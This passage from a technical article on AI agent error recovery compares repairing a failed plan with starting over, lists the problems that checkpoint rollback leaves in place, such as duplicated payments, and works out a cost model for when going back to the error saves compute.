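| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 86.3% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 58.7% | 68.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.3% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 55.0% | 61.7% | 58.3% |
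| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 25.8% | 34.2% | 10.8% |

Repair was clearly better than a new plan for Gemini and Gemma, and clearly worse for Nemotron and the version of GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The other four differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

Nemotron's success rate fell from 25.8% to 10.8% with REPOT, which is suspicious because REPOT attempts a repair only when the first plan fails. Even if every repair failed, the rate should have stayed at 25.8%. The first plans or the scoring must have differed between the two tests.

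A fairer comparison uses only the problems on which the first plan failed under both methods. Gemini solved 17.9% of 112 such problems with repair and 3.6% with a new plan. For the other three configurations in this comparison, a new plan did at least as well as repair. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning repaired none of 226 failures but solved 8.4% of them with a new plan.

The simulator locates the first illegal move exactly, but the first mistake may be an earlier legal move that leads to a dead end. The repair would then start from a position that is already bad. Enabling roaming on line B is also a legal call, so this type of check would accept step 4 and the later steps that depend on it.

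In another experiment with 550 cases, Mazaheri planted one wrong move about a third of the way through a correct plan. GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning solved 59.6% of the cases when it resumed from the saved position, and 94.5% when it started from the beginning with the same information about the failure. For Gemini, the figures were 80.7% and 82.4%. With only the error message, GPT-5.4-mini solved 3.1% and Gemini 20.7%.

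Information about the failure therefore mattered more in these puzzles than keeping the finished work, which favours restarting with a good description of what happened. But a new puzzle plan takes one model call however long it is, while an agent that starts over has to repeat every tool call.

Mazaheri also proposes that the system ask for a new plan if less than 15% of the first one was legal, and repair it otherwise. The evidence for this rule is preliminary, but the rule fits the idea that going back is only worthwhile when there is enough good work to keep.

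### What rollback leaves in place

A rollback can restore only what the system saved. Some agent frameworks save the conversation and the task's progress, others save project files, and a few save an entire virtual machine. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks and looked for five problems.

| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
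|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The conversation returns to an earlier state, but the files don't | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The agent remembers passing a test, but the files are from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of employees includes someone who has left | 11.4% |
| The second attempt takes a different path | A random selection of tests misses a defect that it caught the first time | 67.7% |
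| The agent loses the record of an outside action | A payment went through, but the agent sends it again | 2.3% |

A retry to correct an error is supposed to produce a different result, so a different path isn't necessarily a problem. It becomes one when an approval or test result from the first attempt carries over to work it never covered.

The 2.3% probably understates the risk in customer service, because most of the tested tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects elsewhere. Checkpoints that save more don't remove this risk. E2B, which saves a virtual machine's files and memory, showed neither of the first two problems in the table, but restoring a virtual machine does not recall an email or reverse a payment.

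Changing when the system saves its record doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the action came first, because a restored agent can repeat an action it has already taken, and in 93 when the save came first, because the agent can skip an action it never took. These are not failure rates for ordinary use, since the interruptions came at the worst possible moment.

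One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each request that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Another is a log of outside actions that survives the rollback. In the roaming run, enabling roaming twice on the same line may be harmless, but charging the customer twice for a roaming package is not. The log should also include messages to the customer, because the customer will remember them even if the rollback removes them from the agent's context.

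### When going back pays

Whether going back to the error takes less compute than starting over depends on how many steps it saves, how much it raises the chance of success, and how often the reward model identifies the right step. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the first mistake is at step 25. A fresh run succeeds with probability 0.3, and a run resumed from just before the mistake succeeds with probability 0.5.

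Starting over until the task succeeds takes 40 / 0.3 = 133 steps on average. Going back keeps 24 steps and redoes 16. If the location is right with probability *a* and a wrong location always leads to failure, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5*a*. The average number of steps is then

16 / (0.5a) = 32 / a.

This is less than 133 when *a* is above 0.24, so going back pays if the location is right more than about 24% of the time. The calculation assumes a fresh, independent diagnosis for each attempt, no cost for the diagnosis, and 16 repeated steps even when the location is wrong. In general, the required accuracy is

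(steps redone / total steps) × (success from scratch / success from the clean prefix).

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The mistake is at step 5 | 54% |
| The mistake is at step 35 | 9% |
| The clean prefix has no better chance than a fresh run (both 0.3) | 40% |
| A fresh run succeeds only 10% of the time | 8% |
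| Each diagnosis costs as much as 10 agent steps | 39% |
| The cost is the amount of text the agent reads | 38% |

The last row matters because an agent may have to reread its history at every step, so later steps take more compute. If step 1 requires reading one unit of text, step 2 two units and so on, a 40-step run requires reading 820 units. The last 16 steps are 40% of the steps but account for 520 of those units, or 63%. Storing the processed history between steps reduces this difference.

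Rahman and colleagues' best accuracies were 26.8% for failed software runs and 32.3% for failed terminal runs. Both are above 24% but below several other values in the table. Going back therefore looks most promising for late mistakes, where there is more earlier work to save.

In the 40-step example, restarting five steps before the predicted location as a safety margin would mean redoing 21 steps instead of 16 when the prediction is exact, or about 31% more steps. The margin is worthwhile if it raises the chance of starting early enough by a relative increase of more than about 31%, for instance from 30% to 40%.

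If the judge gives the same answer every time, the system needs a limit on retries. Suppose the location the judge gives has a 50% chance of being right. After one failed retry from there, that chance drops to 33%, and after two it drops to 20%. Since 20% is below 24%, the system should then start over.

Shen and colleagues found that a labelled first mistake is often a poor guide to where the chance of success drops, so agreement with human or model labels is not the same as the accuracy in this calculation. A developer could measure directly whether going back helps by retrying a sample of failed runs both from the predicted step and from the beginning, with the same feedback and budget.
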